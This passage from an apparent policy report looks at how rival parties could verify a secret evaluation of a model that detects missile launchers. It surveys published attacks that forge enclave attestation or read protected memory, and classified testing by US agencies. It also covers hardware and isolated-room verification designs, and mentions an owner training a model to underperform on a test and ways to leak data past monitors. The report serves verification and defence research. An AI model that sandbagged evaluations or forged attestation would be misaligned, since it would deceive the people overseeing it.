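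The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5, the memory in current servers, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date, and signing keys from software running in an AMD enclave. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a three-minute attack, although the attacker must also control the machine's operating system.

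Anyone who steals an attestation key from one machine can use it to sign a report for any computer. A model owner could buy a server, extract its key and sign a report stating that an ordinary, unprotected computer is an enclave running the agreed test. The state would find the signature and hashes in order and upload its 1,000 images. The model owner could then read all of them and report any score. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the essential step of this attack with commercial software. They ran AI programs without any enclave protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check, using a report from a different computer.

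The weakness arose when Intel gave up some safeguards so that enclaves on servers could protect up to a terabyte of memory. Enclaves on personal computers had those strong safeguards but could protect only 512 megabytes. On servers, the same data at the same place in memory always encrypts to the same value, so an observer who sees values repeat can gradually work out what they mean.

Server enclaves also don't check that the data they read from memory are current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that exploits this gap by making the processor keep reading old data as if they were new. The attacker must control the server's software but needs only one brief visit to the machine, to install the interposer. On Intel's TDX, the team read the private memory of another user's virtual machine and then restored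 it, so that the victim saw no sign of tampering. They also made their own virtual machine pass attestation as if it were running trusted software. An optional stronger mode of TDX prevents attackers from reading the memory but not from forging the attestation.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop runs at the memory's full speed, while earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow it down. That slowdown might have helped an inspector detect the attack. DDRop became public less than three weeks after Google announced its pilot, which relied on TDX.

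Intel and AMD do not treat most of these attacks as faults to repair. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to De Meulemeester and others. The trade publication SC Media reports that neither company plans to fix the TEE.fail attack. Intel could not easily fix chips already in use, because the company says a microcode update cannot change how they encrypt memory, as Chuang and colleagues report.

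### Attacks that need no physical access

Two further attacks on AMD's enclaves appeared in 2026, and neither needs extra hardware. In *Mior* (2026), a dishonest operator uses software to stop the chip from setting up part of its memory protection, and can then read and change a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL*, published in November, recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces they leave in the processor. Enclaves are supposed to withstand hostile software on the host, so the makers' argument about physical attacks does not cover these attacks. AMD gave the SKYFALL flaw an official vulnerability number.

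An attacker can also target the connection to the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker can let a user check a genuine enclave and then divert the user's data to a different, compromised machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real services, including one that Meta built for WhatsApp. The attestation report shows which software a machine runs, but not where the machine is. In the launcher test, the state could therefore check a sound enclave in a neutral country and still send its images to a computer in the model owner's capital.

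### Why a state is a harder opponent

A business that rents an enclave usually trusts the data centre's physical security and wants protection from hostile software or other customers. It can also expect the cloud company not to spy on it, because a company caught doing so would lose customers. Intel and AMD can therefore reasonably exclude physical attacks from their security promises. In the launcher test, however, the machine might be in a building owned by a government with a strong interest in the machine's contents.

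The risk depends on who hosts the machine. The model owner can attack the enclave to see the images if it is the host, and the state can try to steal the weights if it is. In the 2026 pilot, the machine was in Google's cloud, so Google kept control of its weights, but an attack by the host would have exposed the evaluators' prompts.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways in which an attacker could reach the hardware, including dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and legal orders to open a data centre. Most of these would be difficult for a criminal, but a government can employ the technicians, intercept the delivery and issue the order itself. It can also spend far more than the academics did, and it has a strong reason to keep a new attack secret. The flaws described here are public because researchers chose to disclose them, so an up-to-date enclave is safe only from published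 attacks that the makers have fixed.

Governments may also have influence over the chip makers. Anyone who controls the keys a maker uses to certify its chips could certify a fake one. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China or Russia would have to consider whether the US government could obtain those keys. Rivals would therefore first need to find hardware that both accept.

A state cannot remedy a leak of secret images the way a cloud customer can change a leaked password, because it cannot change what its camera recorded or how its crews hid their launchers that day. Withdrawing trust from a flawed enclave protects the next test but does nothing for images that someone has already copied.

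Part of the remedy is to secure the machine's location as well as its chip. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users verify that a machine is in a secure location, or accept only particular processors that they know to be in one. Users would then reject a forged report from any other computer. Two governments could go further and treat the server like the equipment in a warhead inspection, choosing it together, examining its memory modules, jointly installing the host software and guarding the machine until the test ended. They could also carry in the weights and images on encrypted drives, so that the server needed no network connection.

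These precautions would make the published attacks much harder, because installing an interposer requires opening the machine and the software attacks require control of the host. But the guards and seals would then provide much of the security expected from the enclave. The enclave would mainly protect the files from the people in the room, and would offer little protection if one side had altered a chip or a memory module before the server arrived.

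## Government testing in classified facilities

Governments already test AI models on secret material, and they mostly rely on locked buildings and security clearances to protect it. If the state in the launcher example wanted to test a model made by one of its own companies, the company would send a copy to a secure government building. Staff with clearance to see the images would run the model there and read its answers. An official would then decide what information could leave the building. The defence ministry might get a full report and the company a summary, with nothing released to the public.

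### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

In the United States, AI developers deal mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge of weapons if it refuses to discuss them. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

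Developers rely on the government's knowledge, just as the government relies on their models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* explains that the company runs many tests itself, but that national security tests depend on expertise that only institutions such as CAISI and their partner agencies have. CAISI draws on other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce's subjects include "conventional military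 capabilities", which could cover a model that finds launchers, though NIST describes no such test.

In a classified test, government evaluators see both the model and the secret questions. The developer learns whatever findings they pass on, and the public learns very little. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or play down its findings. Others think the move might bring more money to the centre, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

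### The classified review of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a more formal kind of secret test in Executive Order 14409, which concerns models that are good at hacking. The order would not cover a launcher detector, but an imagery test could divide the work the same way.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) orders several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA decides which models reach the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The access comes with rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of theft by insiders. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Taking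 part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any licensing requirement.

Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers, so some secrecy is hard to avoid. But as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out, customers will not know which tests the agencies ran, what counted as a pass or how one model compares with another.

The White House has kept the rules of the review secret too. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had announced the review framework was finished without disclosing its contents or who had seen it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly commented on a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. In November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses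 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them under freedom-of-information law.

Secret findings can have large public effects. According to an August 3, 2026 letter from five Democratic senators, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30.

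The senators asked what standards the administration uses for such decisions, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could challenge a finding. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. A launcher test could use the same format. The public part could give the question, the number of images, the threshold and whether the model passed, while the annex could list the launchers it missed. Readers without clearance would still have to trust that the annex supported the public part.

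In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. She proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. They might well catch an error by the NSA, but a foreign government would be unlikely to regard them as independent because they depend on the Defense Department.

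### Accrediting models that read satellite images

The American agency closest to the launcher test is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the armed forces and intelligence services. Since January 2023 it has run the imagery part of Maven, the Pentagon's program for using AI to detect objects in images and video.

In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) launched a pilot program to accredit computer vision models, called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the country might have to apologise if a model misidentifies an object (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). He wanted everyone who builds these models for the Defense Department to work to the same standards.

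NGA (2024) describes accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of a program's development and test procedures. An assessor might therefore ask how the developers chose their test images and whether they kept those images separate from the training data. Good answers make a high score more believable, but unlike a score on secret images, they don't show how many launchers the model finds.

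MeriTalk reports that Whitworth later said NGA had created formal criteria and a standard model card (a document describing what a model is for and how well it works). NGA had accredited two models, one from its own Maven program and one from another intelligence agency. In the Maven case, NGA was judging its own work. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that by May 2026 NGA was also inviting companies to submit models for a 90-day accreditation process. Accreditation could help them win government contracts.

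NGA has published little that would let an outsider judge the models. Its launch statement gives no pass mark and doesn't describe any test images. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that Maven can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", which could mean a recall of 70% or 99%.

NIST runs a more open version of this testing on data that are sensitive but not classified. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes "sequestered" tests, in which NIST keeps the test data to itself so that nobody can train a model on them. Data owners send NIST their data and learn how well leading models handle them, while model owners submit their models and learn how they compare with others. NIST sees both the data and the models, protects them as controlled unclassified information, and publishes the results. It planned to begin testing in the summer of 2026 with quantum dots (tiny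 semiconductor devices), genetic data and events in video.

This is the trusted third party option, one of five that Rajore and colleagues proposed for private benchmarks. It would suit the launcher test if both sides trusted NIST and the images were less secret. An agency could also run the same procedure in a classified building, but it probably could not publish the results. NIST also warns that scores on its few datasets may not carry over to new data, and the same would be true of scores on 1,000 launcher images from one country.

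### A nuclear classifier built without the secrets

An agency can sometimes turn its secret knowledge into something less sensitive and share that instead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, did this with Anthropic in a project the company announced in 2025. The two organizations wanted a classifier to identify conversations in which someone might be trying to build a nuclear weapon. The NNSA could not give Anthropic classified weapons information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

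Anthropic describes how they worked around this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment probing Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge.
2. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
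3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. If its only errors were missed prompts, nearly three quarters of the test prompts were worrying. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still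 have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80.

A 2% error rate would matter a lot in practice. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were worrying, such a classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 2,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic then used the classifier on a share of its real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who were trying to misuse the model and did not know the classifier was running. The company says it performed well but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations.

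The same approach would work less well for launchers. The state could share a list of visible features, such as vehicle length and number of axles, and the model owner could generate artificial images from it. But the state would leave out its methods of hiding launchers, which make them hard to find in real images. A model could do well on the artificial images and still miss most of the launchers in a forest.

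### Hashmarks: public questions with hidden answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a test that anyone can take, so it needs no secure building. It is meant for subjects such as biological weapons, where publishing the correct answers would be dangerous. The organiser publishes the questions in plain text but the answers only as hashes. A model owner can hash the model's answer in the same way and check whether the two hashes match.

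Several experts write questions and send them to the organiser with hashed answers, so the organiser does not know the answers. The organiser passes each question to the other experts, who return hashes of their own answers. If enough experts answer and their hashes agree, the question goes into the test.

A hash changes completely if the answer differs by a single letter, so each question needs one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer must also be hard to guess, because anyone can hash a list of possible answers and look for a match. Bricman slows this down with a function that takes about a minute per hash on one processor core. Each hash also includes the question, so an attacker has to start again with each question and cannot use a table made in advance.

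The table shows how long it would take to try every possible answer to one question at that speed.

| Type of answer | Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A number from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 17 hours | 1 minute |
| One square kilometre in a region 1,000 kilometres across | 1 million | 2 years | 17 hours |
| Ten random letters | 141 trillion | 268 million years | 268,000 years |

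A slower hash would not protect a yes-or-no answer, because it would slow down honest users as much as attackers. In the launcher test, an honest model owner would hash one answer for each of the 1,000 images, which takes 17 hours on one core. In the same time, an attacker could hash "yes" for every image and learn every label, since any image that did not match must be a "no".

The random numbers that hid the labels in the zero-knowledge test would not work here, because people taking the test need to hash their own answers in the same way. Longer answers are also at risk if the attacker has a fairly good language model. If the right answer is among the model's 100 best guesses, one processor core can find it in under two hours.

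Hashmarks also leaves the questions public, which would expose the secret images that serve as questions in the launcher test. The state could hash the images as well, but a model cannot find a launcher in a hash. Bricman also acknowledges that the method cannot make anyone answer honestly. A model owner who runs the test alone could report a lower score than the model achieved.

### Who can believe a classified result

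For a government evaluating its own side's model, cleared testing has large advantages over the cryptographic methods. The model runs at full speed, and the testers can look at every image and answer. If the model misses 60 launchers, they can check whether the labels are wrong, the launchers were under trees or someone loaded the files incorrectly, then test it on new images the same day. They can also check the images for decoys.

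The model owner and the data owner still have to trust the building's staff. The company in the launcher example would have to rely on contracts and the law to stop officials from copying its model. CAISI has begun to study ways to reduce the need for this trust. It signed a research agreement in March 2026 with OpenMined, whose software ran the enclave pilots, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). They plan to work on evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The agreement is meant to inform voluntary standards. NIST's example is measuring how much AI improves productivity, so a test on military images may be a long way off.

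Nobody outside the government can easily check a classified result. An agency might exaggerate a model's score to protect its budget, or understate it to hide what the armed forces can do. Courts, legislators with clearance and internal inspectors can uncover some of this, but they are also part of the government.

Even close allies cannot count on access to new models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) describes reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. For Anthropic, this was the second refusal in a month. The institute had worked with Anthropic on the 2024 enclave pilot, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

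A rival state has much less reason to trust a test in a classified facility. In the launcher example, the model may belong to a rival government, which would have to send it into a building run by the state whose launchers it is designed to find. The rival's engineers could not watch the test properly without seeing the images, but if they were kept out, the host state could copy the model and report any score it liked.

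## Tests between rival states

Suppose the launchers belong to China and the model to the United States, or the reverse. Neither government would send its files to a computer the other had built or guarded, or rely on the other's inspectors. So assume the inspectors are a joint team, with equal numbers from each country, who watch each other as closely as they watch the test.

Secure multi-party computation would let each government use its own chips in its own country, but the fastest versions work only if neither side cheats. Most proposals for rivals instead bring the model and the images to one place. They differ in who supplies the machines and what stops them from leaking secrets.

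| Proposal | Who builds the hardware | What leaves the test | How cheating comes to light | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves in existing chips | A few companies, mostly American | A signed pass or fail | The chip's signed report on its software | On sale, but open to attack by a state |
| A jointly guarded data centre | Commercial suppliers, under inspection by both sides | A pass or fail | Guards, seals and examination of spare machines | No working example |
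| AI chips with a guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | An international project, or each bloc separately | A signed pass or fail | A tamper-proof case and factory inspections | Design studies |
| The MIRI design | Each side, plus a third country | Hashes, and a pass or fail | Separate computers must reach the same result | Working draft |

### Enclaves in existing chips

The two governments could start soonest with enclaves, because they can already buy chips that have them. The enclave would take in encrypted weights and images and return a signed pass or fail result.

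*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats testing a rival's model as one of three goals that an AI treaty might set. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They think enclaves could help. The owner would run the model in an enclave during normal use to show that its code and weights match those tested. For a launcher model, that would mean sending a rival regular reports from a military intelligence centre.

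They also warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and researchers have since published attacks that support this warning. They add that even a secure test of the right model might not measure the right thing, because the science of evaluating AI is still young.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reach a similar view after interviewing 18 experts. They compare six ways for states to check each other's AI work. Security features built into the chips could eventually leave the least room for error, but they also pose severe security problems, since one country may have to rely on suppliers it doesn't trust. The paper lists what is missing:

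- a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design
- open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure start-up, encrypted memory and tamper protection
- adoption of those designs by the makers of leading chips

Until then, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get round these features.

### A data centre that both sides guard

Both reports also discuss computers that rivals would secure together. Baker and colleagues call them "trusted clusters" and list them among what still has to be built. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that all parties are confident will not leak. They call it "a tall order" and want work on it to start early.

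In the reports, such a place is needed mainly for re-running parts of a rival's AI training, which can take many chips. The launcher test needs only one server, so it would be much easier to arrange. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and setting up one guarded room is harder diplomatically than technically.

The two governments could buy 50 ordinary servers, pick one at random for the test and take some of the others apart. If one side had tampered with five of them, it would have a one in ten chance of getting a tampered server into the test. Examining 20 of the others would reveal at least one tampered server more than nine times in ten, if the examiners could recognise the tampering. The examiners would probably miss a flaw that the manufacturer had built into all 50.

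Afterwards, both sides would want to know that the machine had kept no copy of the secrets. One method is to fill its whole memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it. If a machine with 80 gigabytes of memory used one gigabyte to hide images, it would be missing one eightieth of the random data, and 300 requests would expose the gap about 98% of the time. Clearing a machine's working memory this way takes tens of minutes, and clearing its disks takes hours. Crushing a single server in front of both teams might be simpler, but nobody could then examine it for tampering.

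### Chips with a guarantee processor

A different approach builds the safeguards around the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a FlexHEG. An AI chip sits in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*, which handles everything that goes in or out. If anyone tries to open the case, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be public so that any government could examine it.

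In the launcher test, the weights and images would arrive encrypted, and only the guarantee processor could decrypt them. The processor would check both against their commitments, pass them to the AI chip, count the launchers found and sign a pass or fail result.

Petrie and colleagues list this kind of mutually private test among the main uses of the device. They also suggest that armed forces might want to show that a system "is not capable enough to be a threat to others". One such claim would be that the system's recall on a rival's launchers is below 50%. But they say that making such tests work against an owner who has trained the model to do badly is a very difficult open problem.

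*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers having rival states vet an existing design for the device or develop a new one jointly. Either approach could leave doubts about hidden weaknesses. The paper mentions two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, that people have suspected the National Security Agency of weakening on purpose.

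If the blocs can't work together, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Suppose the model finds 90 launchers and one bloc has rigged its processor to report a pass. The other processor reports a fail, so the device locks and nobody receives a false result. Other countries could also trust the device, as long as the two blocs were not colluding.

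The two guarantee processors would still need a case that both sides trusted, perhaps several nested enclosures from different blocs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. They leave the details of connecting the two processors for later work. The AI chip could still come from a single maker. The guarantee processors could stop it from sending secrets out, but they could not stop it from missing launchers by design unless they repeated its calculations elsewhere.

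Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch the factories, using cameras, staff from each bloc and manufacturing equipment that makes only the approved design. Inspectors would also test about one in every thousand finished devices. If a rival had compromised 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. That may be enough for a treaty that covers many thousands of chips. But the launcher test needs only one device, and a single tampered device would escape this check 999 times in 1,000. Drawing the device at random from a large stock would help more.

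Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, though early ones may be less secure. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be designed and tested in under two years, and that owners could then fit it to existing chips. Aarne and Petrie say that states with very few of the devices could reserve them for testing finished models, which would still build much of the confidence those states want.

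### Drones and other military systems

Aarne and Petrie also consider putting FlexHEGs inside weapons. A state might want to prove that its drones need human approval before attacking, or that they comply with certain laws of war. The guarantee processor in each drone could sign a statement about the drone's software.

If the processor only reports, the owner can break its promise at any moment and stop the reports. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it to and could respond in kind. A processor that enforced rules could offer more, because it would also limit what the drone did in future. Aarne and Petrie call the idea "still quite speculative" and leave several questions open:

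- How can engineers turn a treaty promise into a rule that a chip can check? A processor could confirm that someone had pressed a button, for example, but not that the person had looked at the target.
- How can a rival check the rule without learning how the rest of the drone works?
- How can engineers build in the processor so that nobody can replace it with an unrestricted one when a war starts?
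- How can other states confirm that the engineers have done this, again without learning too much?

Petrie and colleagues also call the replacement problem very difficult. It is worse for drones than for data centres, because foreign guards cannot follow a drone into the field.

A model that searches satellite images would more likely run in a military data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the computers there could have no outside connection, and that only short, verifiable statements of compliance would leave. They concede that a rival would also worry about civilian computers secretly doing the same work. That worry is hard to resolve for a launcher detector, because it can run on a single chip.

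### The MIRI design: separate computers in an isolated room

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building AI chips that two rivals can both trust. Researchers have shown they can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace elements in its silicon. This leaves the wiring unchanged and is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Three decades of work on trusted electronics for nuclear inspections have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computer, and both inspect only simple parts, such as glass fibres.

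The design is mainly for monitoring a rival state's data centre. Devices called *network taps* copy the traffic going in and out of the AI computers and send only hashes of it to the monitoring state, while the data centre's owner keeps the data. Later, the monitoring state picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data into an isolated room, where other computers re-run the work. The hashes act as commitments, so the owner can't substitute more innocent data.

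This would suit a launcher model in daily use. If 1% of its recorded answers were false, 300 random checks would find at least one of them 95% of the time, however many images the model had processed. A one-off test with a pass mark needs more checks. If the model found 98 launchers and its owner changed two answers to reach a pass mark of 100, a random sample of 300 of the 1,000 images would include a changed answer only about half the time. The inspectorate should therefore re-run all 1,000, which takes little computing.

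Cankaya's room protects one country's secrets from the other, while the launcher test has secrets on both sides. With a few changes, it could work like this:

1. The state and the model owner publish commitments to their files. They then send the files into the room through *data diodes*, links that carry light in one direction only. One end has a laser but no sensor, and the other has a sensor but no laser.
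2. Splitters, made of fused glass fibres, send identical copies to three computers. The state built one, the model owner built another and a third country built the last.
3. Each computer checks the files against the commitments, runs the model on every image and scores the answers.
4. The computers compare results. If all three agree, the pass or fail goes out. Otherwise, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.
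5. On its way out, the message passes through a converter that turns light into an electrical signal and back again. This removes anything that a computer has hidden in the light or its timing. More splitters let both sides check that the converter has not changed the message.

A computer simple enough to be secure is too slow to run a large model. Each side's secure computer could therefore send the heavy computation to a fast commercial chip and check the results. The chip would never receive the expected answer, so a compromised chip could not simply repeat it.

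The three computers have to agree exactly, but rounding can make their totals differ if they add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose they keep three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But a computer that adds the two small numbers first gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. If the model reports a launcher only when the total is above 100, the computers will disagree about that image. Cankaya's remedy is to record the details that determine the order of the sums, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of items processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact re-runs with Qwen3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

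All three computers process all the secrets, so no data must leak from the room. For the monitored data centre, Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden radio or power-line signals below thousands of bits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, someone could send out a 0.3-megabyte image in 40 minutes. If the files contained coordinates, sending the positions of all 200 launchers, each to the nearest square kilometre in a region 1,000 kilometres across, would take about four seconds. The isolated room therefore has to meet a much stricter standard than the data centre. It may need only three racks of equipment, so guards could watch it closely.

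A computer rigged to fail can also leak information. The model owner's computer could stop whenever a particular image showed a launcher under trees, even if the state's computer worked correctly. Each run would then give the model owner one bit of information. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate. Either side could also use a fault to block a result it didn't like, since its own computer would have the score before anything left the room. FlexHEGs with paired processors have the same weakness.

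Cankaya assumes that both sides want to cheat without being noticed. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. This makes defence easier, because inspectors need to catch a cheat only once. The assumption is weaker for nuclear launchers, because a government might accept the embarrassment of exposure if it could learn how to find most of a rival's missiles. Cheats could also blame a mismatch on an accidental fault, such as one caused by a stray cosmic ray. The two sides would need an agreed procedure for telling an accident from an attack, which Cankaya leaves open.

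The design uses mostly ordinary parts, and Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. But it is a draft offered for criticism, and nobody has built the whole system. Open questions include how to install the equipment securely and how to power it.

If zero-knowledge proofs become fast enough, they could replace the isolated room. Cankaya points to a scheme by Guo, Qu and colleagues that hides both the architecture and the weights of a convolutional network, a common type of image model, and reveals only the model's approximate size.

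### Can computation replace inspectors?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, doubt that arms control is ready for military AI. Past treaties relied on physical measurements, such as neutron counts under the INF Treaty, but no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will not do harm. Inspecting AI weapons would also require a computer that every country trusted with sensitive measurements, which would be unprecedented.

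Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to inspect than biological research, because software is intangible and changes quickly. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal inspection system after decades of negotiation. They attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the fact that most of the research also has peaceful uses.

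They propose measuring the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI, which can be counted. They suspect that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. A launcher detector may be an exception, since it is small but could threaten a nuclear force. Baker and colleagues' methods might also miss it, because they deal with thousands of chips working for months.

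Petrie and colleagues, by contrast, write that a neutral body would ideally inspect everything and reveal only its conclusions. But it is extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust. A processor with a public design could do the inspection instead, so no foreign inspector would need to see the images or the model's weights.

Fujimoto and Benz are only partly right about measurement in the launcher test. Recall is a number that anyone could reproduce by running the same model on the same images. However, it depends on which images the state chose as well as on the model, whereas a neutron count measures the warhead in front of the detector. Their argument is stronger for broader promises, such as that an AI adviser will not escalate a crisis, because they know of no method for checking those.

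Computational methods still need inspectors. FlexHEGs need foreign staff in chip factories, and Cankaya's design needs guards and regular checks of the cables. But these inspectors examine equipment instead of secret data. A state that would never show a rival its launcher images might well let the rival's engineers examine a glass fibre under a microscope.

Baker and colleagues also propose interviews, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary spying, which need little new technology. In the launcher test, useful witnesses might be engineers who had prepared a weaker model or soldiers who had set out decoys. How much they revealed would depend on how many people were involved and how loyal they were.

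### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By late November 2026, the United States and China had begun to talk about AI, but they had announced no plan to test each other's models. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September as part of their trade negotiations. Later that month, President Xi made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing crises. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the Chinese statement gave few details.

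Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement. She therefore sees them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and misunderstandings between rivals, rather than as arms control. Fujimoto and Benz also think it may be too early for AI arms control and consider such measures useful in the meantime. One such measure could be a joint trial of a public model on commercial satellite images, which would let engineers from both countries practise the procedure without risking secrets.

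Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

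Even if both governments kept this promise, the question behind the launcher test would remain, because a model could find 150 of the 200 launchers and a human officer could then order the strike. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

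## What the result itself gives away

Suppose two rival governments agreed on a machine, guarded it well and ran the launcher test without a leak. Neither would have seen the other's files, but at least one party would still have the result. Encryption, proofs and enclaves can protect the test's inputs but not its result, because the test is run so that someone can learn it.

### How much a result can carry

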